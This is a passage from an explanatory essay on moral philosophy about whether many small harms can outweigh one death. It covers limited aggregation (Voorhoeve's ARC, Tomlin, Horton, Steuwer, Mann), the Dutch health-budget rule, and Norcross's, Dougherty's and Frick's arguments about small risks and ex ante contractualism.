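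Majority rule and unanimity rule both treat voters as equals in the sense that the result never depends on who cast which vote. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine individual preferences, call this anonymity. A rule that always gave Al what he wanted would not be anonymous. The two rules differ in what happens after a tie. Under majority rule, one person changing sides always breaks the tie, a property called responsiveness, while under unanimity rule it may not. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority isn't responsive either, but few people would say that it treats some voters as inferior. Muñoz concludes that equality requires anonymity but not responsiveness, and Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaker needs responsiveness.

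Kamm has another argument, which avoids tie-breaking:

1. Bob's death alone would be as bad as Al's death alone.
2. The deaths of Bob and Cait would be worse than Bob's death alone.
3. So the deaths of Bob and Cait would be worse than Al's death alone.

Muñoz replies that Taurek can reject the first step by saying that the two deaths are "on a par." Neither is worse, but they are bad in different ways, so we can't swap one for the other in every comparison. For example, I might be unable to rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea, even after the seaside hotel offers a free breakfast. If the two weeks had been exactly equal, the breakfast would have made the seaside week better.

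Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but conjectures that no argument from neutral premises can refute or establish it. This conjecture weakens Parfit's closing line. It also means that people who compare one at a time must either follow Taurek about the five or accept responsiveness as a further principle, which doesn't follow from equal treatment alone.

### Many paralysed people against one death

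Even a successful tie-breaker works only when there is a tie. In Curran's case, ten people face quadriplegia and one faces death, so there is no tie. Pairwise comparison favours the one, and would still do so if the ten were a million. The same can happen when every loss is a death. If the one has 40 years left and each of the million has 30, pairwise comparison again favours the one, who stands to lose the most.

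Most people would save the million in both cases. Scanlon wanted to allow for this judgment by letting "relevant" lesser harms count. But Otsuka writes in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* that Scanlon was also tempted to say that a rescuer should prevent the greater harm to one person even when the harm to each of the many is serious, and that he found this view hard to resist given his other commitments.

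Otsuka argues that the strict view also makes some choices impossible. Four people can't move any of their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores two limbs and further pills do nothing. For the fourth person, each pill restores one limb. The doctor has four options:

| Option | The first three people | The fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three regain two limbs | Regains none |
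| 2 | Two of them regain two limbs | Regains one |
| 3 | One of them regains two limbs | Regains two |
| 4 | None of them regains any | Regains three |

With each step down the table, a pill that would have restored two limbs for one person instead restores one limb for another. So a doctor who compares people in pairs prefers option 1 to option 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. But between options 4 and 1, the fourth person stands to gain three limbs and nobody else more than two, so the doctor prefers 4 to 1. Whichever option the doctor chooses, the doctor prefers another. Someone willing to add up the benefits can escape this cycle by preferring option 1 to option 4.

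Otsuka concedes that people who add up only some losses can also end up in a cycle, through a long series of slightly milder pains like Norcross's. But each tiny step in such a series may hide a small mistake, as Li suspected, whereas the doctor takes only four steps, all of them large.

Pairwise comparison can go wrong even when it produces no cycle. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) considers three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet, whose levels of well-being are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose we could change these to 3, 1 and 2. Tom would gain two units and the others would lose one each, so Tom has the strongest claim and pairwise comparison tells us to make the change. Yet the result is the same three levels in a different order, which seems no better.

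In *The Distribution of Numbers*, Munoz-Dardé imagines a disease that kills one in every hundred million people in their mid-teens. Researchers could find a cure, but only if society gave them all the money it now spends on education, the arts and the humanities. Munoz-Dardé grants that if anyone has a claim of need, a teenager with this disease does. Few people would close every school to meet that claim, even though each pupil would lose only an education while the teenager would die.

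## Letting only serious enough losses count

Limited aggregation fits the judgments of people who would save one life rather than relieve any number of headaches, but would let one person die to prevent a million people from being paralysed.

The philosopher Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, worked out the version that most later writers discuss and called it Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. It has five rules:

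1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

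Without the fourth rule, this would be full aggregation with extra weight for the worse off.

Suppose a rescuer can either save one person with 40 years left or prevent a number of people from spending 40 years paralysed from the waist down. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, uses an estimate that each year of paraplegia takes away 0.3 of a healthy year, so each of these people stands to lose 12 healthy years. Voorhoeve thinks this loss is relevant to a death, so the rescuer adds the losses together. Going by years alone, four people would outweigh the death, since together they would lose 48 healthy years and the person who dies would lose 40. ARC's third rule raises the number by giving extra weight to the death, because someone who is dead is worse off than people with paraplegia. ARC doesn't fix the extra weight, but Dutch health advisers once proposed multiplying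 each loss by its yearly burden. Each case of paraplegia would then count as 3.6 and the death as 40, so it would take 12 people to outweigh the death.

If the other people face a mild headache that lasts a day instead of paraplegia, their claims are too weak to be relevant to a death. The rescuer leaves those claims out of the sum and saves the life, even if a billion people would get headaches.

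One-minute delays are also too small to count against a death, so the rescuer saves the person with 40 years left, however many people are delayed. The minutes still have value, though. If nobody were dying and the strongest competing claim were one person's lost hour, a minute might well be relevant, and 30 million of them would easily outweigh the hour.

### What someone may put before a stranger's life

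Voorhoeve sees ARC as a compromise between adding and pairwise comparison. He thinks each gets something right, so a rescuer should add up claims unless the result differs too much from what the person with the most at stake could ask for.

To decide whether a weaker claim counts against a stronger one, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks us to imagine that the weaker claim is ours and that we care as much about our own welfare, and as little about strangers, as morality allows. If we could then put our claim before one stranger's stronger claim, the weaker claim is relevant.

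Someone who will become paralysed without a dose of medicine may take it even if a stranger will die without it. Giving it away would be admirable but is not a duty. Keeping it to avoid a headache, however, would be wrong. Headache sufferers therefore have no standing to complain when a rescuer saves a life instead of curing their headaches, since they would have had a duty to give up the medicine themselves.

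John Halstead, a critic of ARC, objects that one could make endless adjustments of this kind, and that this one seems designed to produce the verdicts people already wanted. Voorhoeve replies that every moral theory gets some of its support from the verdicts it explains, and that the line between claims we can and can't sympathise with matters in its own right.

Another worry is Parfit's objection to Taurek, that people's permission to put themselves first doesn't extend to bystanders. Voorhoeve, like Taurek, bases what a rescuer should do on what people may do for themselves, but he draws a weaker conclusion. A rescuer choosing between one paralysis and one death must still prevent the death. The permission only lets paralyses count toward a total, which can outweigh the death if there are enough of them. Even so, the test gives a better reason for not counting headaches than for counting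 paralysis. If even the sufferer may not put avoiding a headache ahead of saving a life, nobody may. But it is less obvious why a rescuer with no special tie to the paralysed person should care that the person could have put themselves first.

### How long a delay would have to be

Voorhoeve tentatively holds that people needn't give up more than a few months of healthy life to save a young stranger. He would therefore put the cut-off at 0.33 of a healthy year (about 120 days, or 174,000 minutes) or lower. At 0.33, a delay half as bad as losing the time altogether (*f* = 1/2) would have to last about eight months to count against a death. If *f* is a third, it would have to last a year.

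If a loss of 0.33 of a year counts, a fairly small number of people with that loss can outweigh the death of someone with 40 years left. About 121 of them together lose as much as the person who dies, before giving that person any extra weight for being worse off. But if 30 million people each lost 100 healthy days, or 8.2 million years in total, a rescuer using this cut-off would still save the one life because each of those losses is too small to count.

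The cut-off could easily be lower. Someone who thinks morality requires us to give up at most a week to save a stranger's life would count losses of more than a week, and about 2,100 people with such losses would be enough to outweigh the death. If the limit were a day, about 14,600 people would be enough. A single minute would count only if people were allowed to let a stranger die rather than give up a minute of their own time, which hardly anyone believes.

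Small losses can also build up within one person's life, and Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, suggests judging a whole policy instead of each decision in it. In the imaginary country where rescues keep everyone waiting 17 hours a day, each person would lose 174,000 minutes in less than six months. Someone who accepts ARC could therefore object to the rescues there but still save one person when doing so delays everyone else by a single minute.

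### A fixed line or a sliding weight

ARC compares every claim with the strongest one against it. An alternative is to use a fixed threshold. Voorhoeve describes one such view, from work by Roger Crisp and Campbell Brown, on which a certain level of well-being is enough. Any gain to someone below that level outweighs any gains to people above it, however large or numerous. Among gains below the level, both size and number count.

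On this view, a rescuer would save the person with 40 years left rather than spare a crowd of comfortable commuters a short delay. But if the 30 million were refugees already below the line, their lost minutes would count, and enough of them could outweigh the death. Whether the dying person is saved would then depend on how well off the others are, rather than on how little each of them would lose.

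Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, avoid this by drawing the line between kinds of loss. Losses above it threaten what anyone needs for a good life, such as basic health, the ability to think and the chance to form relationships. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers fall below it. Losses above the line always count against each other, but those below it never count against those above. How long a loss lasts also matters, so a minute of paralysis probably falls below the line, but several hours might not.

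For delays, this view gives the same verdict as ARC about one lost minute but a very different one about lost hours. If being trapped on a train for five hours counted as a loss above the line, and was as bad as losing five hours of life, about 70,000 such delays would equal the loss of 40 years of life. Under Voorhoeve's cut-off, no number of these delays would equal that loss.

Liao and Lim accept some awkward results. If a one-inch cut is just deep enough to threaten basic health and a 0.9-inch cut isn't, a rescuer should prevent a single one-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts. Enough one-inch cuts would also outweigh a death. And a rescuer should save one person's limb rather than give a million people a million dollars each to spend on luxuries. They reply that the two cuts differ in kind, even if they look similar, and that the line may be fuzzy. But people who doubted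 Dorsey's line between harms that end a life project and harms that don't will probably doubt this one too.

Their preferred version has another drawback. They think we have no duty to prevent losses below the line, which implies that someone who could save 30 million people a minute each by waving a wand would do nothing wrong by choosing not to.

Alec Walen also compares each claim with the strongest competing one, but without an abrupt cut-off. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, explains that on Walen's model a claim may gradually lose weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, until the claim has no weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight falls in a straight line from 1 for a loss of 40 years to 0 for a loss of 0.33 of a year. The table gives the number of people whose losses would balance one person's loss of 40 years.

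| Each person loses | People needed with a cut-off | People needed with a sliding weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 16 |
| 1 year | 40 | 2,400 |
| 6 months | 80 | 19,000 |
| 124 days | 118 | 467,000 |
| 120 days or less | No number | No number |

The sliding weight avoids a sudden jump at 120 days, because losses just above that point hardly count. But it also discounts serious losses. Two thousand people who each stood to lose a year would not outweigh the one person, although together they would lose fifty times as much. A gentler curve would reduce this problem but make the change near the cut-off more sudden.

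### When there are three options

Suppose a rescuer can save one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. Voorhoeve assumes that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. Under ARC, the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia, because the fingers don't count while someone can be saved from death. But if the dying person can no longer be saved, the fingers count and the rescuer should prevent the billion lost fingers.

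Norcross, Parfit and Halstead find this perplexing. A rescuer who isn't sure whether the dying person can survive would have to find out, even though the rescuer won't save that person either way. The pairwise choices also form a cycle, the same problem that faces anyone who accepts each step in Norcross's series of ever milder harms but not the conclusion.

Voorhoeve answers with a case about a spare room. We may live alone rather than take in an asylum seeker, because hosting someone for months goes beyond duty. But if an old friend we have promised to host asks to stay, we may no longer keep the room empty. We may still offer it to the asylum seeker instead, which does more good than keeping the promise. So the friend's request can change what we ought to do even if he never gets the room, and it makes sense to check for his email. In the same way, the dying person's claim can rule out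 helping with the fingers even if it is not the claim we satisfy.

In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve doesn't solve the problem. Mann thinks that ARC picks the right option in a similar case with one death, 100 serious injuries and a million headaches, but goes wrong in others because a claim's relevance under ARC depends on the choice as a whole. She would judge relevance only between pairs of options. A headache can then be a reason to prevent the headaches rather than a serious injury, but no reason to prevent them rather than a death. In *The Relevance View*, a summary of her doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) concludes that defenders of limited aggregation have to make this change because ARC as it stands can't meet the objection.

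### Adding people to both sides

In the cases so far, everyone on the same side has faced the same loss. Tomlin shows that ARC becomes ambiguous when they don't. His examples assume that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are not relevant to a death.

The fourth rule compares each claim with the strongest one competing with it, which could mean the strongest claim on the other side. Suppose group A is one dying person, group B is ten people facing severe impairment, and B narrowly wins. One person facing mild impairment then joins A, and a billion people facing mild impairment join B. The newcomer in A counts, because the worst anyone in B faces is severe impairment. The billion in B don't count, because someone in A is dying. If the first decision was close enough, the newcomer in A reverses it, and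 the rescuer saves two people instead of a billion and ten.

Losses could instead be compared with the strongest claim anywhere, including on their own side. A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people facing mild impairment, who outweigh ten people elsewhere facing severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. Mild impairment is too minor to count beside a death, but severe impairment still counts, so the ten now outweigh the one dying person. On this view, the crew should turn around, abandoning a group because someone in it needs help even more urgently.

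Tomlin concludes that ARC has to violate either the principle that equal claims should get equal weight, whichever side they are on, or the principle that adding a person in need to a group shouldn't make the group less worth saving. He tries two further readings of the rule, and both violate the second principle. He had been prepared to accept limited aggregation until he found these cases. The fixed line avoids both problems because a mild impairment counts either on both sides or on neither.

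In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) defends ARC on the first reading, in which each claim is compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Her later account of reasons suggests why this might be fair. The mild impairment in A is a reason to save A rather than B because nobody in B would die if we did, whereas the mild impairments in B are no reason to save B rather than A because somebody in A would die. Identical losses can therefore count differently depending on what happens to the people on the other side. This explains the difference in treatment, but it doesn't make it any easier to accept leaving a billion and ten people without help for the sake of two.

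In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer changes the rule instead. The rescuer balances claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and may balance a claim only against others that are relevant to it. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto counting a kind of loss that is irrelevant to their own, if counting it would prevent their rescue.

This gives sensible verdicts in both of Tomlin's cases. In the first, the dying person vetoes the mild impairments, so they don't count for either side, and the ten people facing severe impairment still win. In the second, the 100 people with mild impairments are on the dying person's side. Counting them helps the dying person, so there is no veto, and the lifeboat keeps going. The veto also prevents a trivial loss from breaking a tie. If a rescuer can save either Alan's life or Bob's, and saving Bob would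 also spare someone a minute's delay, Alan can insist that the minute shouldn't decide it.

Steuwer's view also has a drawback, because adding the same claim to both sides can reverse its verdict. Suppose group A has one person with a severe impairment and eleven with mild ones, while group B has eleven people with moderate ones. Ten moderate impairments balance the severe one, ten mild ones balance the last moderate one, and A wins by one mild impairment. Now add one person with a severe impairment to each group. The newcomer in B vetoes counting the mild impairments, which would otherwise prevent B's rescue, so B wins. Steuwer accepts this because the newcomer in B is owed a justification that nobody in B was owed before. The reversal is much less disturbing than the lifeboat case, but it is the kind that made people suspicious of ARC.

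### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation leads to one of two unacceptable results. Hart (2024) sets out the argument in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using an example of two hospital wards, only one of which can get treatment.

| Ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 person dying | 5 people each losing a limb |
| 100 people facing paraplegia | 1,000 people each losing a finger |

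Hart assumes that lost limbs are relevant to a death and that five lost limbs outweigh one death. Lost fingers are not relevant to a death, but they are relevant to paraplegia. Four lost fingers balance one case of paraplegia, so a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases.

Suppose that at first Ward 1 has only the dying person and Ward 2 has only the people losing fingers. The hospital should save the life. Then the 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward 1 and the five people losing limbs arrive in Ward 2. If the hospital weighs the lost limbs against the death, the limbs outweigh it. It then weighs the lost fingers against the paraplegia, and the fingers outweigh that too, so it treats Ward 2. But the hospital should have treated Ward 1 before the new patients arrived, and those added to Ward 1 are more numerous and worse off than those added to Ward 2. This is the first result,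 and Hart agrees that no acceptable view can imply it.

If the hospital treats Ward 1 instead, it runs into the second. Before the wards merged, it might have faced two separate choices. It should then have treated the five people losing limbs rather than the dying person, and the people losing fingers rather than those facing paraplegia. Those two groups are now together in Ward 2, and the hospital treats neither.

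Steuwer and Hart both point out that limited aggregation can't avoid this second kind of result. The groups can also be paired the other way. The hospital should save the dying person rather than the fingers, and it should prevent the paraplegia rather than save the limbs. Both winning groups are then in Ward 1. If groups that win their separate comparisons always had to win together, the hospital would have to prefer each ward to the other.

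Hart therefore tries to show that the second result is tolerable by comparing it to football. A team can lose even if each of its players is better than their counterpart, because the other team plays better together. Claims also affect each other, since whether losing a finger counts depends on who else is in danger.

This needs a rule for matching claims, and Hart proposes matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. In the merged wards, lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death. Once the hospital has matched the limbs with the paraplegia, nothing in Ward 2 can outweigh the death, so the fingers stay irrelevant and the hospital should choose Ward 1. When each group was in a separate choice, it had no closer match. Hart thinks closer matches also allow better explanations, because it is more respectful to tell someone losing a limb that others would have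 lost the use of both legs than to mention a completely different kind of loss.

Horton has an example meant to show that it is absurd for the verdict to depend on whether the choices are made together. Someone has two buttons on the left, to save either the first or second of two groups, and two on the right for another pair of groups. They can press one button on each side, but their arms are slightly too short to reach both sides at once. The verdict would then seem to depend on the length of their arms. Hart replies that reach is irrelevant. As long as each choice leaves the other open, there are two decisions, however quickly the person makes them. They become one decision only if the choice on the left restricts the choice on the right, as when the hospital has to treat a whole ward.

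The reply works in the button case, but the example points to a real problem for limited aggregation. On that view, hospital managers who merge two wards, or a ministry that combines two budgets, can change who ought to get treatment without changing anyone's illness. Its defenders have to say that grouping people together sometimes matters morally.

Hart also thinks that Steuwer's view has a version of the first result. If so, Hart's matching rule is stronger than Steuwer's veto, though under both, two groups that would each win separately can lose when combined. Mann's defence keeps ARC's simple structure but treats equal claims unequally. The fixed line keeps all these principles of consistency, but it treats losses just above and just below the line very differently. These differences don't affect the choice between one death and 30 million one-minute delays, because everyone in the crowd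 loses the same amount and every version saves the life. In a real crowd, though, losses would vary, because somebody would miss an operation or a job interview.

### The Dutch rule

In 2006, the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care, a government advisory body, proposed something close to limited aggregation for the health budget. Voorhoeve reports that the Council wanted no public funding for treating conditions that take less than a tenth of a healthy year from an otherwise healthy person each year. People could still pay for treatment themselves.

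Nail fungus, which makes toenails unsightly and can destroy them, was not serious enough to count. About 27 percent of Europeans have it, according to one estimate, but under this rule no number of cures could take priority over saving one young person's life. Erectile dysfunction, at exactly 0.1, was just serious enough.

Above the line, the Council would have allowed many smaller losses to outweigh a death. For each healthy year gained, it would pay up to €80,000 multiplied by the yearly burden of the condition. Saving a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years, with a burden of 1, would be worth up to €4.8 million. Preventing ten years of erectile dysfunction, with a burden of 0.1, for 600 men would gain 600 × 10 × 0.1 = 600 healthy years, worth up to €8,000 each, or €4.8 million in total. Treating 601 men would therefore take priority over saving the 20-year-old.

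The government at first rejected the plan, apparently because it was unwilling to let cost-effectiveness be central to decisions about life and death. In 2012, a coalition of Liberals and Labour endorsed both parts in outline and promised to remove treatments for low-burden conditions from compulsory health insurance.

Voorhoeve defends limited aggregation because a dying person can fairly object if the money goes to treating toenails. Surveys give the view some support, though he calls the evidence low in quality. He also points to the public outrage in Oregon after officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness in 1990 and put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis. Daniel Hausman thinks the outrage came from compassion for the dying, not from a belief in limited aggregation. Voorhoeve replies that ARC rests partly on compassion, since applying it involves putting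 ourselves in each person's position in turn.

But he thinks that the Council drew the line in the wrong place. A 20-year-old with a condition that costs 0.09 of a healthy year every year until 80 would lose 5.4 healthy years. The Council would not fund a cure, although nobody is obliged to give up five years of life to save a stranger. Someone who loses 0.1 of a healthy year in a single year would qualify, though their loss is only a fifty-fourth as large. Voorhoeve would count the loss over a lifetime, so his own cut-off is 0.33 of a year in total.

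The cutoff is also abrupt. Under the Council's formula, a treatment that removed a burden of 0.1 for a year would be worth up to €800. At 0.09, the formula would give €648, but the rule allows nothing. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off but never ignores anyone, would apply the formula to smaller burdens too. If nail fungus took away 0.01 of a healthy year per year, a year's relief would be worth €8. Few treatments would be that cheap, so in a country the size of the Netherlands the result might be much the same. But with enough patients and a cheap enough cure, treating nail fungus could still take priority over saving a life.

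Broome objects that almost nobody who works in health care believes small benefits should count for nothing. British hospitals give patients painkillers for headaches, and he has never heard anyone complain, though the money would eventually cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve answers that the pills cost very little and that comfortable patients recover better and talk more openly to staff. He adds that people may be willing to pay more for a health service that treats their minor ailments, in which case the pills don't take money from anyone.

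He adds that a minor ailment sometimes turns into a serious one. Nail fungus occasionally leads to dangerous infections, and the Dutch body that applies the policy found that it would often be inefficient to identify in advance the patients who will have complications. A health service could then treat everyone for the sake of those few. This is a good answer to Broome, but it weakens the Council's rule, because a health service following the rule might have to pay for treating nail fungus, the condition that was supposed to illustrate it.

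Tomlin's more basic objection is that ARC applies to claims that cannot all be satisfied together, but a health budget can usually cover some patients of every kind. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. It can save a dying person very cheaply, treat a few people with severe impairments at enormous cost, or treat a great many people with mild impairments for very little each. Under a rule like the Dutch one, the hospital ignores the mild impairments because somebody is dying, and spends the rest of its money on the severe ones. But the hospital will save the dying person anyway, so ignoring the mild impairments does not help that person.

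The hospital could instead take the claims in stages, first deciding whether to save the dying person or spend that money on other claims relevant to a death, and only then comparing the remaining claims. That solves the first problem but creates another. Suppose saving the dying person costs $500,000, treating each of 40 severe impairments costs $25,000, and treating each of 10,000 mild ones costs $100. At the first stage, $500,000 would treat 20 severe impairments, which together outweigh the death. The other $500,000 then goes to treating 5,000 mild impairments, since 250 of them cost as much to treat as one severe impairment and together outweigh it.

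Yet ten or eleven severe impairments would have been enough to outweigh the death. If the hospital stopped there, it could treat thousands more people with mild impairments, but with money that could have saved a life. Tomlin doesn't know which of these would wrong the dying person, and the people he asked disagreed.

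## Small risks of death and everyday convenience

So far, the person with 40 years left has been certain to die unless everyone else waits. In practice, convenience usually makes someone only slightly more likely to die. Lazar points out that people take ibuprofen for minor headaches and then drive, although the drug can cause dizziness and a dizzy driver can kill someone. Highway authorities plant trees along roads because they look nice, and sooner or later a driver will probably hit one and die.

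Hardly anyone objects to these practices, or to driving to the shop for popcorn. But across a country over many years, they are almost certain to cause deaths, and each benefit is small. Someone who thinks that no number of small benefits can outweigh a death has to explain why it is acceptable to keep doing these things.

### Five million trips to the pharmacy

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, turned this observation into an argument with two premises:

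1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

Dougherty explains how Norcross supports each premise. For the first, Norcross uses a case in which someone can direct a deadly gas either to kill one person for certain or to expose five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each. Exposing the five million would kill five of them on average. The chance that nobody would die is only about 0.7 percent, and the chance that two or more would die is about 96 percent. So it seems better to let the gas kill the one person.

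To support the second premise, suppose someone with a headache can drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, at a tiny risk of dying on the way. The trip seems worth making. If so, it is presumably worth making for each of five million people with the same headache and the same risk.

This argument does not rely on the long series of ever milder harms in *Comparing Harms*. Its first premise compares deaths with deaths, and its second compares each person's own headache with that person's own risk. This makes it harder to reject on the grounds that death is a unique kind of harm. If a death were infinitely worse than a headache, a one-in-a-million risk of death would be infinitely worse too, and nobody should drive to the pharmacy. If a risk that small did not matter at all, five million such risks would not matter either, even though they would kill about five people.

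The first premise is plausible because we think about what will probably happen to the five million as a group, and the second because we think about each person's prospects. Someone who consistently judged in only one of these ways might reject one of the premises.

### Would a traveller take the bargain?

In the running example, we can replace the certain death with a risk spread over the crowd. Each of 30 million travellers can save a minute by accepting a 1-in-30-million risk of losing 40 years of life. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the risk shortens each traveller's expected life by about 0.70 minutes, or 42 seconds. Accepting the risk is good for them if a minute of delay is more than 0.70 times as bad as a minute of life lost.

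The break-even value of *f* is the same as before, but each traveller is now comparing one minute with a 30-millionth of 40 years. Letting travellers weigh their own risks against their own time gives the full aggregator's answer without adding anything across people.

The official money values suit this choice better than they suited a rescue, because they are prices for small risks. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per expected death, a 1-in-30-million risk of death costs about 46 cents. The table shows what USDOT's prices for travel time imply.

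| Where the traveller saves the minute | Value of the minute | Largest risk worth running to save it |
|---|---|---|
| On a local trip | 36 cents | 1 in 37.7 million |
| On a trip between cities | 47 cents | 1 in 29.1 million |
| Waiting for public transport | 73 cents | 1 in 18.9 million |

By these figures, a typical traveller would refuse the bargain on a local trip, barely accept it between cities and readily accept it on a platform. The same test applies to Norcross's pharmacy trip. A one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $13.70, and many people would probably pay that to get rid of a headache that would otherwise last all day.

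The figures for one minute are less reliable, because hardly anyone can think clearly about a risk of one in 30 million. Dougherty admits that his thoughts about a one-in-a-billion risk are "suspiciously like" his thoughts about no risk at all.

But the argument requires only that some risk be small enough to be worth taking to save a minute. Suppose that risk is one in 100 million, which is well worth taking at the official prices, even on a local trip. If 30 million people take it every day for a year to save a minute each time, each of them saves about six hours and about 110 of them die.

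### Two antidotes

Dougherty's version doesn't rank outcomes at all and asks only what people may do.

Someone has swallowed a poison that will give them a headache and then kill them. You can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one will certainly save their life but won't help the headache. The chancy one will almost certainly save their life and relieve the headache, but it has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If you may drive a friend to the airport to spare them the subway, despite the small risk of a fatal crash, you may surely bring the chancy antidote.

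Suppose a different person needs an antidote each day. If you may bring the risky one to Smith today, you may bring it to Roberts tomorrow, and so on for as many people as you like. After a billion people, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has died, and after ten billion the chance is over 99.99 percent. With enough people, you can be practically certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will be spared their headaches.

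Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about a result, it is also wrong to make that result almost certain. So if you may keep bringing the chancy antidote, you may also cure about a billion headaches rather than save one life. But most people think it would be wrong to sail to the island with the headaches and leave Jones to die on the other.

The step from one person to many is the easiest to question. Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* that "We can usually ignore a very small chance", but not when we take it a great many times. Dougherty thinks this gets independent risks wrong. Suppose you leave home on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. Whether to go back depends on how likely it is that you did, how bad a fire would be and how inconvenient it is to return, not on whether you went back last week. If the total convenience isn't worth the total risk, the convenience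 isn't worth the risk on any one day.

It would be different if each antidote taken made the next one more dangerous. Dougherty describes a fast lifeboat that has a one-in-100-million chance of sinking with one child on board, and the chance doubles with each extra child. If sparing a child a few uncomfortable hours justifies a risk of at most one in 30 million, two children may board but a third may not, because the risk would then be one in 25 million. With the antidotes, the billionth person runs the same risk as the first, and could reasonably ask why they should keep their headache just because many strangers have already been cured.

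Dougherty concludes that the two judgements are inconsistent, but doesn't say which one to give up. We may be wrong about Jones, because nobody can really imagine a billion headaches, or about everyday risks, which we have a motive to excuse because we take them all the time. If we are wrong about everyday risks, we would have to stop doing anything pleasant for our friends that carries any risk of killing them, such as driving them to the airport, serving them sushi or kissing them.

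### Judging before or after the death

Contractualists, who ask whether we can justify a choice to each person it affects, have tried to keep both judgements by looking at people's prospects. The best-developed version is in the work of the philosopher Johann Frick, especially *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015). Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, explains it using one of Frick's cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. There are three vaccines, and only one can be produced:

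| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive in full health, and 1,000 children whose names we know die |

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths. If we judge the vaccines *ex post*, by what finally happens to each child, both are worse than vaccine 1, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. If we judge them *ex ante*, by each child's prospects, vaccine 2 is the best and vaccine 3 is the worst.

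Frick supports the *ex ante* view by asking us to choose for one child at a time. Suppose Ann's life in full health would rate 10, her life with a paralysed leg 8 and her death 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 for certain, while vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. A parent who cared only about Ann would pick vaccine 2, and so would every other child's parent. If Ann dies, we can still tell her parents that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes, but Rüger notes that Scanlon changed his mind and credited Frick's paper.

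On this view, the rescuer must still save the person with 40 years left who would otherwise certainly die, but we may give travellers the minute when each runs a 1-in-30-million risk and *f* is above 0.70. According to the abstract of John (2014), *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, the *ex ante* view fits our judgements about many cases of disease prevention, but perhaps not all our moral judgements.

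Rüger argues that the *ex ante* view makes too much depend on what we happen to know. Suppose that vaccine 3 is certain to fail for 1,000 particular children because of their genes, but a computer fault has erased their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child has the same prospects as under vaccine 2, so the view permits vaccine 3. If a technician recovers the file, the view forbids the vaccine, although the same children would die if it were used.

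In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which will crack and permanently scar the hostages inside, so that their lives rate 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should spare her, because her losing 10 is far worse than any one of the others losing 0.5.

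Suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage has an average prospect of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So on the *ex ante* view, you should let him kill the person in the ordinary box. Adding up the harms gives the same answer, because 25 losses of 0.5 come to 12.5, which is more than 10. The *ex ante* view was supposed to avoid adding across people, but it does so whenever nobody can tell them apart.

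Dougherty has a similar objection. He imagines a giant roulette wheel that will distribute antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. You can load it with a billion vials of an antidote that saves lives but leaves headaches, or with one vial fewer of a better antidote that also cures the headaches. If a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth running to avoid a headache, the second option gives everyone better prospects. But it means deliberately making one vial too few, which Dougherty thinks is plainly wrong. He reports a reviewer's point that many people who make health and environmental policy come to see no important difference between an identified victim and a statistical one. Dougherty replies that his objection doesn't depend on that difference, since it seems wrong to leave out the vial whether or not we know who will go without.

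The *ex ante* view also has a strange implication in Norcross's gas case. If the gas is sent towards the one person, that person will certainly die, while if it is sent towards the five million, each of them faces only a one-in-a-million risk of death. Because the view compares people's prospects one at a time, it implies that we should send the gas towards the five million, even though we should then expect five deaths instead of one.

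*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view also can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If a practice was justified to them beforehand by their good prospects, it isn't clear why they are owed anything more when they are unlucky.

### The cost of judging by outcomes

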